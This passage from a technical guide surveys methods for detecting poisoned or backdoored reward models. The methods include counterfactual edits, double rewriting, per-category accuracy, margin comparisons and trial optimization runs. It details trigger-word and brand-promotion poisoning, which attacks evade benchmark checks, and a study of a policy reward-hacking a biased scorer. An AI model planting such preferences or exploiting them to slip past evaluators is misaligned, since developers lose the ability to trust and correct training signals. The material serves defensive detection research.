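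The control doesn't erase every effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the 8B model changed its answer 87% of the time. In a test on 4,472 biographies, a larger model leaned less towards "professor" and more towards "nurse" when the biography was changed to describe a woman. The shift was about half a unit on a log-odds scale where individual biographies vary by 15 to 20 units, so it altered the answer in only 0.7% more cases than a paraphrase did. Counting changed answers would nearly have missed the shift, just as counting wins can miss an inflated margin.

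These experiments tested language models choosing answers, but the same control applies to reward models. In the soft-drink example, the tester would also paraphrase each of the 50 responses, changing as many words as the recommendation added, and compute $D_i$ for the paraphrase. If the paraphrase averages 0.10, the recommendation's own effect is $0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35$. If the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts, $t$ falls from 3.5 to 2.5 and the chance probability rises to about 2%. A paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning raises the control's average and makes the test more conservative.

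A control sentence recommending an unrelated product would be safer than one recommending a rival drink. The rival drink sentence matches the edit in length and tone, but poisoning can spill over to similar names, as it may have done from Coca Cola to Pepsi. Subtracting the control would then remove much of the effect the tester is looking for.

### Rewriting twice

Language models tend to improve text while they edit it. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects a probe and corrects for it by comparing two rewritten versions with each other instead of a rewrite with the original.

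Reber and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. They asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the errors. The reward model gave the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so a simple comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. This version, still free of errors, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely correct.

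Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For a response that starts out without the attribute, RATE computes

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big),$$

and for one that starts out with it,

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

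The estimated effect of the attribute is the average of $\delta$ over many responses. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average if two assumptions hold. First, the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the attribute. Second, those side effects contribute to the score separately from the attribute and from the features the rewriter never changes.

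The RATE paper tests its method in two cases where the correct answer was known. The first experiment added more and more typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. Comparing vowel reviews with the rest, or originals with single rewrites, produced an apparent penalty for vowels that grew with the number of errors, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length on its scores, which should be very small. As long reviews in the sample were made more often positive, the simple comparison followed the correlation between length and sentiment, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slowly away from zero, while RATE's estimate didn't change.

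On reward models from the top of RewardBench, simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. One reward model designed to reduce that bias improved less than the simple comparison implied.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, so 50 responses would cost cents. The first assumption is the method's weak point as a poisoning probe. Adding a recommendation makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, so the effect of length doesn't cancel. RATE cancels the effect of the rewriter's general polish, but the tester still needs a control edit or a reference model to account for length. The second assumption is also less safe with an adversary. An attack that rewards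 a brand only in informal replies could break it, because GPT-4o might make every rewrite formal and so remove the condition. It is worth also scoring some unpolished, hand-edited pairs.

RATE produces separate averages for responses that started with the attribute and those that started without it, and these can differ. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test both directions. They train a language model to compare two responses and name behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. They then add each behaviour to the lower-scored response and remove it from the higher-scored one, and count it as confirmed only if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

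On three public reward models, between 35% and 38% of the behaviours that GPT-4o named passed this test. The best of the specially trained explainers reached 41% to 48%. Flawed edits may have caused some of the failures, but the figures suggest that reading two responses and guessing what earned the points is unreliable. When a brand is suspected, the removal test also lets the tester start from replies in which people mentioned the brand unprompted.

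### How much harmless rewording moves the scores

The noise in these probes depends on how strongly ordinary reward models react to changes that shouldn't matter. Wu and colleagues measured this most broadly in reWordBench, which applies 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs and scores the results with ten leading models. Most transformations change the prompt and both responses, so a perfectly stable model would keep its ranking of the two responses. The table gives accuracy before and after transformation for three reward models with 8, 20 and 27 billion parameters. The starting values vary because some transformations apply to only part of the benchmark.

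| Transformation | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 |
| One word deleted from each text | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 |
| Neighbouring-key typos in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
| Translation to Spanish and back, five times | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 83 → 70 |
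| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 |

Fluent paraphrasing lowered the 8B model's accuracy more than typos in nearly a third of the words did. For seven of the ten models, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points, several times the largest fall in clean accuracy in Rando and Tramèr's main experiments. Part of this drop may be legitimate, because the paraphrases may not preserve meaning and the better response in some RewardBench pairs depends on a small detail.

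Accuracy understates the problem for a probe. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations left most rankings intact but changed the scores drastically. If rewording adds a point to both responses' scores, their ranking stays the same. But when the tester edits only one response in a counterfactual pair, $d_i$ includes that point. Rewriting both versions, as RATE does, avoids some of this error.

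A tester can measure the noise floor by running the probe on harmless edits. Suppose that 20 different harmless edits, each applied to the same 50 responses, give average values of $D_i$ between −0.2 and 0.3. The soft-drink recommendation's average of 0.45 is higher than all of them. If the recommendation were just another harmless edit, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring highest. This check requires no assumption about how the scores vary, but reaching 1% would take 99 harmless edits.

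Training can also make a reward model's scores less sensitive to irrelevant edits. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Averaged over all the transformations, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on RewardBench's Chat section and from 9.2 to 5.8 on Safety. The more stable model was less accurate on the original pairs, by 3 points on Chat and 6 on Safety. A developer might accept that loss in a reference model, which needs to react predictably to edits. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same penalty would weaken a planted preference or only make it more consistent.

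### Attributes and prompts that nobody tried

Testing whether a reward model favours praise of Coca Cola reveals little about how it treats Planned Parenthood, which Baumgärtner and colleagues also used as a target. Spillover might reveal something about a similar brand, but there is no reason to expect this for an unrelated organisation. A secret trigger is even harder to find, since the tester would have to guess the word. Similarly, He and colleagues criticise methods that test a fixed list of attributes, because the list may be too coarse and a reward model may have preferences outside it. Testers need another source of candidate attributes, such as a search of the training data.

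The tester also has to pick the right prompts. Wang and colleagues' attack on "How" questions raised the longer response's win rate by 32 percentage points on those questions and by less than one point on others. A length probe on a general mix of prompts, with about one "How" question in six, would show an average rise of between 5 and 6 points. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 7 points, so the tester would most likely conclude that the model's preference for longer responses was normal. Using 50 pairs built only on "How" questions would make the attack obvious.

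A clean result also covers only the form of the attribute used in the edits. A reward model may give the same score with or without an added sentence naming a brand, but still give higher scores to subtler promotion when a system picks the best of many responses. A trial run of that selection against the reward model can test for this.

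## Checking accuracy by category and the shape of the score distribution

A developer needs a specific suspicion to design a counterfactual probe. Without one, the developer can still learn more from an ordinary test set than a single accuracy figure shows. They can compute clean accuracy separately for each category of test pairs, such as medical questions or requests that a model should refuse. They can also examine the spread of the scores and margins instead of only counting wins. Both checks reuse scores that the developer already has.

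### A poisoned category on a public benchmark

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned reward models on RewardBench. They fine-tuned the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 preference pairs from two public safety datasets. Then they flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, trained new reward models on the altered data, and scored all the models on RewardBench's Safety section (740 pairs) and Chat section (358 pairs).

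The labels to flip were chosen in three ways: at random, by the size of an untampered reward model's margins, and by using that model's internal features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured the safe answer.

| Labels flipped | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30% | 89.39% | 94.86% | 89.11% |
| 5%, at random | 92.84% | 84.08% | 93.92% | 84.64% |
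| 5%, by margin | 77.70% | 57.54% | 81.08% | 54.47% |
| 0.5%, by internal features | 83.11% | 89.11% | 86.89% | 90.78% |
| 1%, by internal features | 79.73% | 89.11% | 84.19% | 91.06% |
| 2.5%, by internal features | 78.11% | 87.71% | 82.16% | 90.78% |
| 5%, by internal features | 71.76% | 91.34% | 75.14% | 90.50% |

With 5% of the labels flipped based on internal features, the 1B model got 152 more safety pairs wrong and 7 more chat pairs right. The safety loss is more than ten standard errors, while the chat gain is about one, so the gain is probably noise.

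Random flips barely changed the safety score, as expected for scattered flips, but lowered the chat score by about five points. Choosing pairs by margin lowered the safety score, but it also brought chat accuracy close to chance, which any developer would notice. The feature-based attack lowered the safety score the most and left the chat score close to its original level. But it is harder to carry out, because the attacker has to train a reward model on the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip.

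Shi and colleagues also varied the settings of their method on the 1B model. Across 13 configurations with 5% of labels flipped, safety scores ranged from 63.4% to 80.1%, while chat scores stayed between 86.3% and 92.2%. With 0.5% flipped, the main configuration did the most damage, lowering the safety score by about 9 points, while the median score was 86.5%, a loss of about 6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and both models are small by current standards, which the paper lists as a limitation.

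### What remains in one combined score

Safety and Chat, the only sections that Shi and colleagues report, each carry 1/4.5 (22%) of the RewardBench score. If the other three sections did not change, the combined score of the 1B model at a 5% poison rate changed by

$$\frac{-20.54 + 1.95}{4.5} \approx -4.1 \text{ points}.$$

At 0.5%, the change is −2.1 points. For the 3B model, the two figures are −4.1 and −1.4.

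Other ways of averaging give similar results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averages the four curated sections and omits Prior Sets. By that measure, the 1B model's score falls 4.6 points at the 5% rate. Counting every pair equally gives Safety 25% of the weight (740 of 2,985 pairs), and the safety losses alone then lower the score by 5.1 points at the 5% rate and 2.3 points at the 0.5% rate.

In the 2024 results of Lambert and colleagues, the best open reward model led the second by 3.3 points (89.0 to 85.7). A drop of 4.1 points would have moved it out of first place, but a drop of 2.1 would not. A developer who knew the untampered model's score would notice the larger drop and might dismiss the smaller one.

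This attack is visible because it damaged a broad category that the benchmark tests directly. Suppose the attacker had instead targeted one topic that makes up a tenth of the Safety section, or 74 pairs, and lowered accuracy on it by 45 points, the same drop the trigger attack caused at a 5% poison rate. The Safety score would fall by 4.5 points and the combined score by 1.0. In the SAFER experiment, flipping 5% of the labels at random lowered the 1B model's combined score by 1.1 points, so the fall would look like ordinary label noise. The same drop on a topic that makes up a hundredth of the section would lower the combined score by 0.1 points, and only seven test pairs would cover that topic.

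### Low category scores with innocent causes

A category score also needs a baseline. The 1B model scored 71.76% on Safety after the 5% attack, which looks alarming only next to its earlier 92.30%. The public models that Lambert and colleagues tested scored from 28.1% to 92.2% on this section, and 71.76% would have ranked near the middle of the list.

Ordinary decisions about data can change a category's score by nearly as much as an attack. According to Lambert and colleagues, the language models Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their makers filtered the preference data. On Safety, alpha scored 74.3% and beta 61.0%, while on Chat, alpha scored 91.6% and beta 95.3%. Someone who compared the two without knowing about the filtering could easily mistake this pattern for a targeted attack on safety.

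Splitting the safety section into subsets shows where a reward model fails but doesn't identify the cause. In 490 of the 740 safety pairs, the correct response declines the request. In the other 250, the request only sounds dangerous and the correct response helps. A reward model that always preferred the response that complies would score 100% on those 250 pairs, 0% on the rest, and 34% overall. Lambert and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in several models trained mainly for helpfulness. Zephyr-7B-gemma, for example, scored 92.4% on the harmless requests and between 25% and 61% on the four subsets that call for refusal. An attack that taught a reward model to prefer compliance would produce the same pattern.

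Shi and colleagues don't report the subsets separately. If all 152 of the 1B model's extra mistakes were on pairs that call for refusal, accuracy on those pairs fell by 31 points, one and a half times the drop in the section score.

The comparison in the SAFER experiment is more reliable because its models differ only in the flipped labels. A developer can approximate it by training a reference model the same way without the suspect data.

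### The cost of testing many slices

Finer slices dilute a corrupted topic less, but every extra slice is another chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares two equally good models on 20 separate slices and flags every difference that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

With the Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold for each of the 20 slices is 0.25%, so a difference must exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. The sample-size formula for separate samples is otherwise unchanged. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, the variances add up to 0.30 and the squared difference is 0.04, a ratio of 7.5. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes $(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 7.5$, or 59 pairs per model, when testing a single slice, and $(3.02+0.84)^2 \times 7.5$, or 112 pairs per model in each slice, when testing all 20.

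| Number of slices | Limit per slice | Pairs per slice, 90% to 70% | Total pairs, 90% to 70% | Pairs per slice, 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 | 196 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 112 | 2,240 | 373 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 140 | 14,000 | 467 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 180 | 180,000 | 600 |

Correcting for the number of slices only about triples the pairs each slice needs, even with a thousand slices. The total number of pairs is large because every slice has to be filled. Overlapping slices reduce that total, because the same pair can count once under its topic and again under its length.

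RewardBench has 23 subsets of 28 to 447 pairs. Testing all of them for a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% requires about 115 pairs in each, and only 11 are that large. Two of the five safety subsets are slightly too small, with 100 pairs each.

Scoring both models on the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed. With 20 slices, ten pairs in one slice that the reference model gets right and the suspect gets wrong are enough to raise an alarm, provided there are no pairs where the reverse happens. If the two models were equally accurate, ten disagreements would all favor the same model only 0.2% of the time. A suspect that fails on an extra 20% of the pairs in a slice will usually produce ten such disagreements within about 60 pairs.

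A tester can also screen every slice first, then retest the flagged ones on new pairs. With 79 pairs in each of 20 slices and the lenient 5% limit, the screen catches a real fall from 90% to 70% nine times in ten and raises about one false alarm. The tester then writes about 93 new pairs for each of the two flagged slices and applies a limit of 2.5% to each. This takes about 1,770 pairs in total instead of 2,240, with the same 80% chance of finding the corrupted slice. Because the second test uses new pairs, the tester only has to correct for two slices rather than 20.

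Slicing helps only if testers think of the right slice. Wang and colleagues' attack on questions starting with "How" lowered safety accuracy on them from 71.0% to 60.2%. Detecting that drop would take about 300 pairs per model if "How" questions were the only slice tested, and 570 if they were one of 20 slices. The pairs would be easy to collect because "How" questions are common, but testers normally slice by topic, not by the first word of the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned brands present the same problem, since a food and drink slice would mix one poisoned name with hundreds of untouched ones. Slicing also can't reveal a secret trigger word, because the word appears in no slice.

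### What to plot

An attack that inflates a margin without reversing any ranking leaves every slice's accuracy unchanged. To see it, the tester has to look at the numbers behind the wins. Four plots cover most of what the scores contain:

- The scores of the preferred and the other responses, as two histograms.
- The margins, which are more informative than the scores because any constant that a prompt adds to both responses cancels out.
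- The extremes of the margins, such as the highest and lowest 1%. Policy training responds most to very large scores, and a histogram squeezes them into a few tiny bars.
- The suspect's margin against the reference model's margin, with one point per test pair and a colour for each slice.

A tester can learn little from the shape of a single model's histogram, because no standard shape exists. Lambert and colleagues recorded every model's score on every RewardBench response. Few models produced a roughly bell-shaped curve, and none produced a bell curve centred on zero. Models trained with DPO gave large negative scores, because their scores add up log-probabilities over the whole response. Some of the better reward models showed an unusually wide gap between preferred and rejected responses. A lopsided histogram, or one with very large margins, is therefore not a warning sign by itself. The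 scores are public, so a tester can at least see how much untampered models differ.

Benchmarks make little use of score margins. Malik and colleagues count them only in the small Ties domain of RewardBench 2, and that domain's score doesn't show which responses have unusual margins.

### Margins with and without the trigger

Rando and Tramèr used margins to show how strongly their poisoned models misjudged responses. For each test conversation, they computed the margin of the harmless response over the harmful one, first without the trigger word and then with it. They normalized both sets of margins and plotted them against each other, for both model sizes and for each poison rate. (The paper's formula for the vertical axis subtracts a score from itself. The second term should be the harmful response's score.)

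For models trained on clean data, the two margins had a strong positive correlation, so the trigger word made little difference. As the poison rate rose, the correlation became negative, then more strongly negative. Adding the trigger then made a model favour the harmful response most clearly in the conversations where it had favoured the harmless response most clearly. The poisoned models had evidently still learned to recognize harm, and the trigger reversed their preference.

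Accuracy measures only part of the poison's effect. It barely fell between poison rates of 5% and 10% because nearly every ranking had already changed by 5%. Reward margins can keep growing after that, which would push a policy trained on those rewards more strongly towards harmful answers.

A tester can use the same plot to check a suspected trigger, and can summarize it with the correlation between the two margins. If the true correlation for a harmless word is 0.9, a sample of 50 conversations will usually give a value between 0.83 and 0.94. A trigger that reverses the model's judgement would give a negative correlation. Both margins come from the same reward model, so this check needs a reference model only to show how much an ordinary added word disturbs the scores.

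Without the trigger, the tester can measure only the reward model's margins on clean prompts. Poisoned labels affect a histogram of those margins only if they also change how the model scores clean prompts. The same is true of the average, spread, extremes and every other summary of clean scores, so no statistical test on those scores can detect poisoning that affects only triggered prompts.

### Comparing two distributions

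If the target is present but rare, the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untampered model's margins average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1.5, so its accuracy is 75%. Poisoning reverses the margins on the target pairs, which make up 1% of the test.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two histograms, measures the largest difference between two samples in the share of margins below any given value. With $n$ pairs in each sample, a difference above $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ is significant at the 5% level. Reversing the margins on the target pairs changes this share by at most 50 percentage points among those pairs, and so by at most 0.5 points across the whole test set. With 2,200 pairs per sample, the test can detect only differences above about 4 points. Detecting a 0.5-point difference would take about 150,000 pairs per model.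 Comparing accuracies on separate samples takes about as many, so the histogram offers no advantage.

Comparing average margins does a little better. Poisoning lowers the average by 0.02 points, and detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 90,000 pairs per model. If both models score the same pairs, the tester can average the differences between their margins. When those differences have a standard deviation of 0.75 on ordinary pairs, about 14,000 pairs are enough.

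An average still hides a few large changes among thousands of small ones, so the tester should also look at the largest differences individually. In the example, the two models' margins would differ by more than 3 points on about 43% of the target pairs but, if ordinary differences follow a bell curve, on only about one ordinary pair in 16,000. A test of 1,000 pairs would contain ten target pairs, and about four of them would differ by that much, while the expected number of ordinary pairs that do so is 0.06.

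Differences between reward models probably have heavier tails than a bell curve, so this estimate probably understates how many ordinary pairs will stand out. Comparing two untampered models shows how many to expect. The tester can then read the 20 or so pairs on which the suspect and reference models differ most. If four of them mention the same company, that name is worth testing with counterfactual pairs.

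Reading the disagreements has two further advantages over slicing. It can expose an inflated margin, since a pair whose margin grows from 0.2 to 5 points stands out even though both models rank it the same way. It also doesn't depend on the test labels, because the gap between the models' margins is the same size whichever response is labeled better, so poisoned labels in the held-out data can't make a disagreement look like a success. As with counterfactual pairs, the tester needs to put the two models' margins on a common scale first, and should look at the raw margins too.

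The method fails if the reference model has learned the same poison, and it becomes weaker if the two models differ a lot for ordinary reasons. If the standard deviation of ordinary differences were 1.5 points instead of 0.75, about 5% of ordinary pairs would have a gap of at least 3 points, and ten target pairs in 1,000 would be hard to pick out from about 50 others. A reference model from a different developer, with a different base model and training data, is likely to have this problem.

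### Score distributions in published work

No published study seems to have used score distributions to discover tampering in a reward model. Entezami and Naseh came close when they compared a poisoned reward model's scores with a clean one's, but they did it to measure their own attack and chose texts from the category they had poisoned.

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) applies a related idea to language models. It calculates an implicit reward by comparing how likely a trained model and a reference model are to give a response. The experiments cover five versions of Llama-2-7B, each with its own backdoor string, and use the original model as the reference. The examples pair a refusal to a request with a compliant answer to the same request with the string added, so the tester already knows the string.

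*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) uses scores in the opposite direction, to look for a backdoor in a language model with a reward model that competition organizers supplied. Responses that a real backdoor produces get large negative scores for harmfulness, and the study examines whether this separates the true trigger from other strings that competitors had found to provoke harmful answers. The approach assumes that nobody has tampered with the reward model.

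*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a poisoned 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released, but it looks for the problem in the model's internal activations instead of its scores.

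## Trial optimization against the reward model

Slices, histograms and edited pairs test a reward model on responses chosen in advance. A policy in training writes its own responses and moves towards the ones that score highest, so it can amplify a preference that looked harmless in pairwise tests, as it did after the label-flipping attack on answer length. Before the real training run, a developer can check for this by briefly training a small language model to maximize the suspect reward model's scores, then comparing its responses with the ones it gave at the start. Repeating this test with a reference reward model shows which changes an untampered reward model would also have caused.

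### Running the trial

The simplest trial uses best-of-N sampling and needs no training. A small language model, the sampler, writes 32 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and both reward models score all 32,000 responses. For each prompt, the tester keeps the response each reward model scored highest and one response picked at random. The random responses show how the sampler normally writes. Because both reward models score the same responses, any difference between their highest-scoring responses comes from the scores.

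In a second round, the tester fine-tunes one copy of the sampler on the suspect model's choices and another on the reference model's, then samples from both copies.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so finding an inflated margin requires a short run of reinforcement learning. This is usually done with PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which both shift the policy towards its higher-scoring samples. Dividing each reward model's scores by its typical margin, as with counterfactual pairs, makes the runs comparable. A run on the raw scores then shows the effect of the inflation itself.

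### What to record

The tester compares the random responses with the top choices, or the policy's responses before and after training, on a list of features:

| Feature | Measurement | Tampering it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Share of responses that name each company, person or group | Promotion or criticism of a target |
| Tone | Label from a language model: positive, neutral or negative | The direction of a planted opinion |
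| Topics | Share of responses that raise a subject the prompt didn't mention | Political or commercial content |
| Length | Average number of tokens | A planted taste for longer answers |
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests declined, and of harmless ones | An attack on a safety category |
| Confidence and flattery | Stated confidence; how often the model gives in when a user objects | Rewards for sounding sure or agreeable |

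Automatic labels are accurate enough to detect large changes. Baumgärtner and colleagues had PaLM 2 label the tone of generated replies and checked 480 labels by hand. They agreed with 90.2% of the labels overall, but with only 80% on Anthropic's data when the attack promoted criticism.

The tester can catch changes that nobody listed by comparing words. For each word, they count the prompts where only the suspect model's choice contains it and the prompts where only the reference model's choice does. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold for each word at 0.00025%. A word that appears only in the suspect model's choices must appear on at least 20 prompts to meet that threshold.

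A language model that compares early and late responses may detect a new style or line of argument that word counts would miss. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a deliberately biased scorer. The scorer was a language model that judged each response against a rubric and added a bonus if the response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six training runs the policy learned to earn the bonus. An agent that could see only the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores dated the start of this behaviour to within 16 steps in five runs and missed by 82 steps in the sixth. Monitors that examined each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The comparison includes no run with an unbiased scorer, so it cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

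### How often a rare response turns up

A reward model can only pick from what the sampler writes. If the sampler gives a certain response with probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

A response with a probability of 0.1% has a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples and a 63% chance in 1,000 samples. Across 1,000 prompts with 32 samples each, the tester can expect it to appear 32 times.

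| Probability of the response | At least once in 32 samples | At least once in 1,000 | Expected number in 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | almost certain | 320 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 63% | 32 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 1% | 0.32 |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.03 |

If poisoning makes the 0.1% response outscore everything else, the suspect model would choose it on about 31 of the 1,000 prompts, while a reference model that scores it like any other response would choose it about once. If the response contains a distinctive word, the word count would flag it. A response half as common would win on about 16 prompts, which is below the limit.

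Further rounds raise the exposure quickly. If fine-tuning after each round teaches the sampler to give the response as often as the suspect model chose it, the share of prompts on which the model chooses it would rise from 3.1% in the first round to 64% in the second and nearly 100% in the third.

In practice, a response is rarely equally likely on every prompt. A sampler might mention a soft drink in 5% of its answers to questions about food and never elsewhere. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts are about food, the average is still 0.1%, but the suspect model would choose the mention on about 16 prompts instead of 31. Sixteen mentions are too few to stand out in a word count over all prompts but easy to notice among 20 food answers, so the tester should count words separately for each topic.

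If a sampler produces a response once in a million samples, a developer needs 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A developer who has the suspect dataset can instead fine-tune the sampler on the dataset's preferred responses, so that it learns to imitate any that an attacker planted.

### Three rounds with poisoned reward models

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment, but as attackers. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model on the preferred replies of each dataset, including the planted ones, which made up 2.3% of the replies in Anthropic's data and 5.1% in the Stanford data. Then they ran three rounds of best-of-32 sampling with each of their 24 poisoned reward models. At each stage, they measured the share of test prompts on which the top-ranked reply named the entity in the intended tone. They counted an attack as successful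 if this share grew over the rounds and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks did.

The table shows seven of the combinations. Its second column gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the planted reply above the one people preferred.

| Target | Planted reply wins | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of Coca Cola, Anthropic data | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
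| Praise of refugees, Anthropic data | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Criticism of Antifa, Anthropic data | 82.8% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| Criticism of Coca Cola, Anthropic data | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Criticism of Pfizer, Anthropic data | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Praise of Coca Cola, Stanford data | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Criticism of Shell, Stanford data | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

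Praise spread further than criticism. On Anthropic's data, praise of each of the six entities ended above 99%, while the most successful criticism on either dataset reached 75.2%. Growth often began early, and a single round at least doubled the share in 16 of the 24 combinations.

Baumgärtner and colleagues identified two thresholds. For the reward model, no attack succeeded unless the planted reply won at least 82.8% of its comparisons with preferred replies, with one exception (criticism of Coca Cola on Anthropic's data). A planted reply has to outscore 31 rivals to be chosen, so a modest advantage over one rival achieves little. For the sampler, every attack succeeded if the share before round 1 was above 5.3%. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean language model that already mentions the entity that often. This is doubtful, because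 six of the 12 attacks in their table that started at or below 5.3% also succeeded.

In three of the six failures, the planted reply won between 87% and 94% of its comparisons, so the reward model was badly compromised, yet three rounds of optimization produced few mentions of the target name. The sampler had trained on planted replies, and the researchers knew which name to count. A trial with an ordinary sampler and no known target would probably miss more compromised reward models.

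Comparing the reward model's choices with a reference model's would recover some sensitivity. Baumgärtner and colleagues also had an untampered reward model re-rank the replies from each stage. Before and just after the first round, it picked few of the replies mentioning the entity that the poisoned model had picked from the same set. Once most replies mentioned the entity, the untampered model picked them too, since there were few others. The two reward models are therefore easiest to tell apart early in the trial, while the sampler still writes replies both with and without the mention.

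### Prompts without the trigger

Rando and Tramèr trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies with PPO against their poisoned 7B reward models. They reused the prompts from the preference data, so the policies saw the trigger in training as often as the reward models had. For evaluation, an untampered reward model scored the policies' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so it could affect the scores only through the answers.

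The backdoor appeared in both policies at a poison rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. At lower rates, one pass of PPO over the data didn't transfer it to the policies, although 0.5% had been enough to corrupt the reward model. With a second pass, 3% was enough, but the effect was weaker than at 5% with one pass. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but the backdoor then spread little to other subjects. A short PPO trial can therefore miss a corrupted reward model even when the trigger is in the prompts.

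On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness of the answers stayed the same at every poison rate. A trial run without the trigger will therefore not reveal the poisoning, however long it lasts.

The tester has a chance of finding the trigger if the trial's prompts come from the suspect dataset, because the attacker had to put the trigger there. At a 5% poison rate, about 50 of 1,000 random prompts would contain it, and at 0.5% about five. The tester can sort the prompts by how much more harmful the suspect model's choice is than the reference model's, then read the top 20 and look for a shared word. Best-of-N sampling may suit this better than PPO, because the reward model's reversed ranking directly determines which response is chosen. It requires a sampler that sometimes complies with harmful requests, since otherwise all 32 samples would be refusals. Nobody seems to have tested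 this approach.

### When the sampler causes the change

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed that a trial can also suggest the wrong cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it gave either a good response that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, sometimes harmful response that didn't. Judges who preferred the better responses therefore also preferred the ones that mentioned "AI". A reward model trained on those preferences learned to reward the word itself, and PPO against that model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

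The researchers then replaced that reward model with four public ones (Skywork, SARM, URM and QRM) that had no connection to the tampered preferences. They first ran a counterfactual test on 1,000 prompts, each with two responses of similar content, one of which repeated "AI". Each of the four models scored the response without the keyword higher in 70% to 87% of pairs, so by this test they were clean.

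During best-of-N selection, however, all four reward models gave higher average scores to responses containing "AI", and the share of chosen responses with the keyword rose as N grew. The Skywork model's average score was −6.3 for responses with the keyword and −37.4 for the rest. The reward models were favoring better-written responses, which contained the keyword more often.

The counterfactual pairs isolate the keyword's own effect on the score, while the trial picks up everything that accompanies the keyword in a particular sampler's writing. A developer who saw only the before-and-after change would blame the reward model. Repeating the trial with a reference model would produce the same growth, which would suggest that the sampler is responsible. Trying a different sampler would also reveal this. With SARM as the reward model and an ordinary Qwen3-4B model as the sampler, the share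 of responses with "AI" fell slightly, from 15.6% at N = 4 to 13.4% at N = 16.

An ordinary sampler may also weaken the signal when the reward model is biased. Hahm and colleagues trained new reward models on the tampered preference data and ran PPO with two ordinary policies. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. With the 500 prompts in their main evaluation, a four-point rise would be just under two standard errors.

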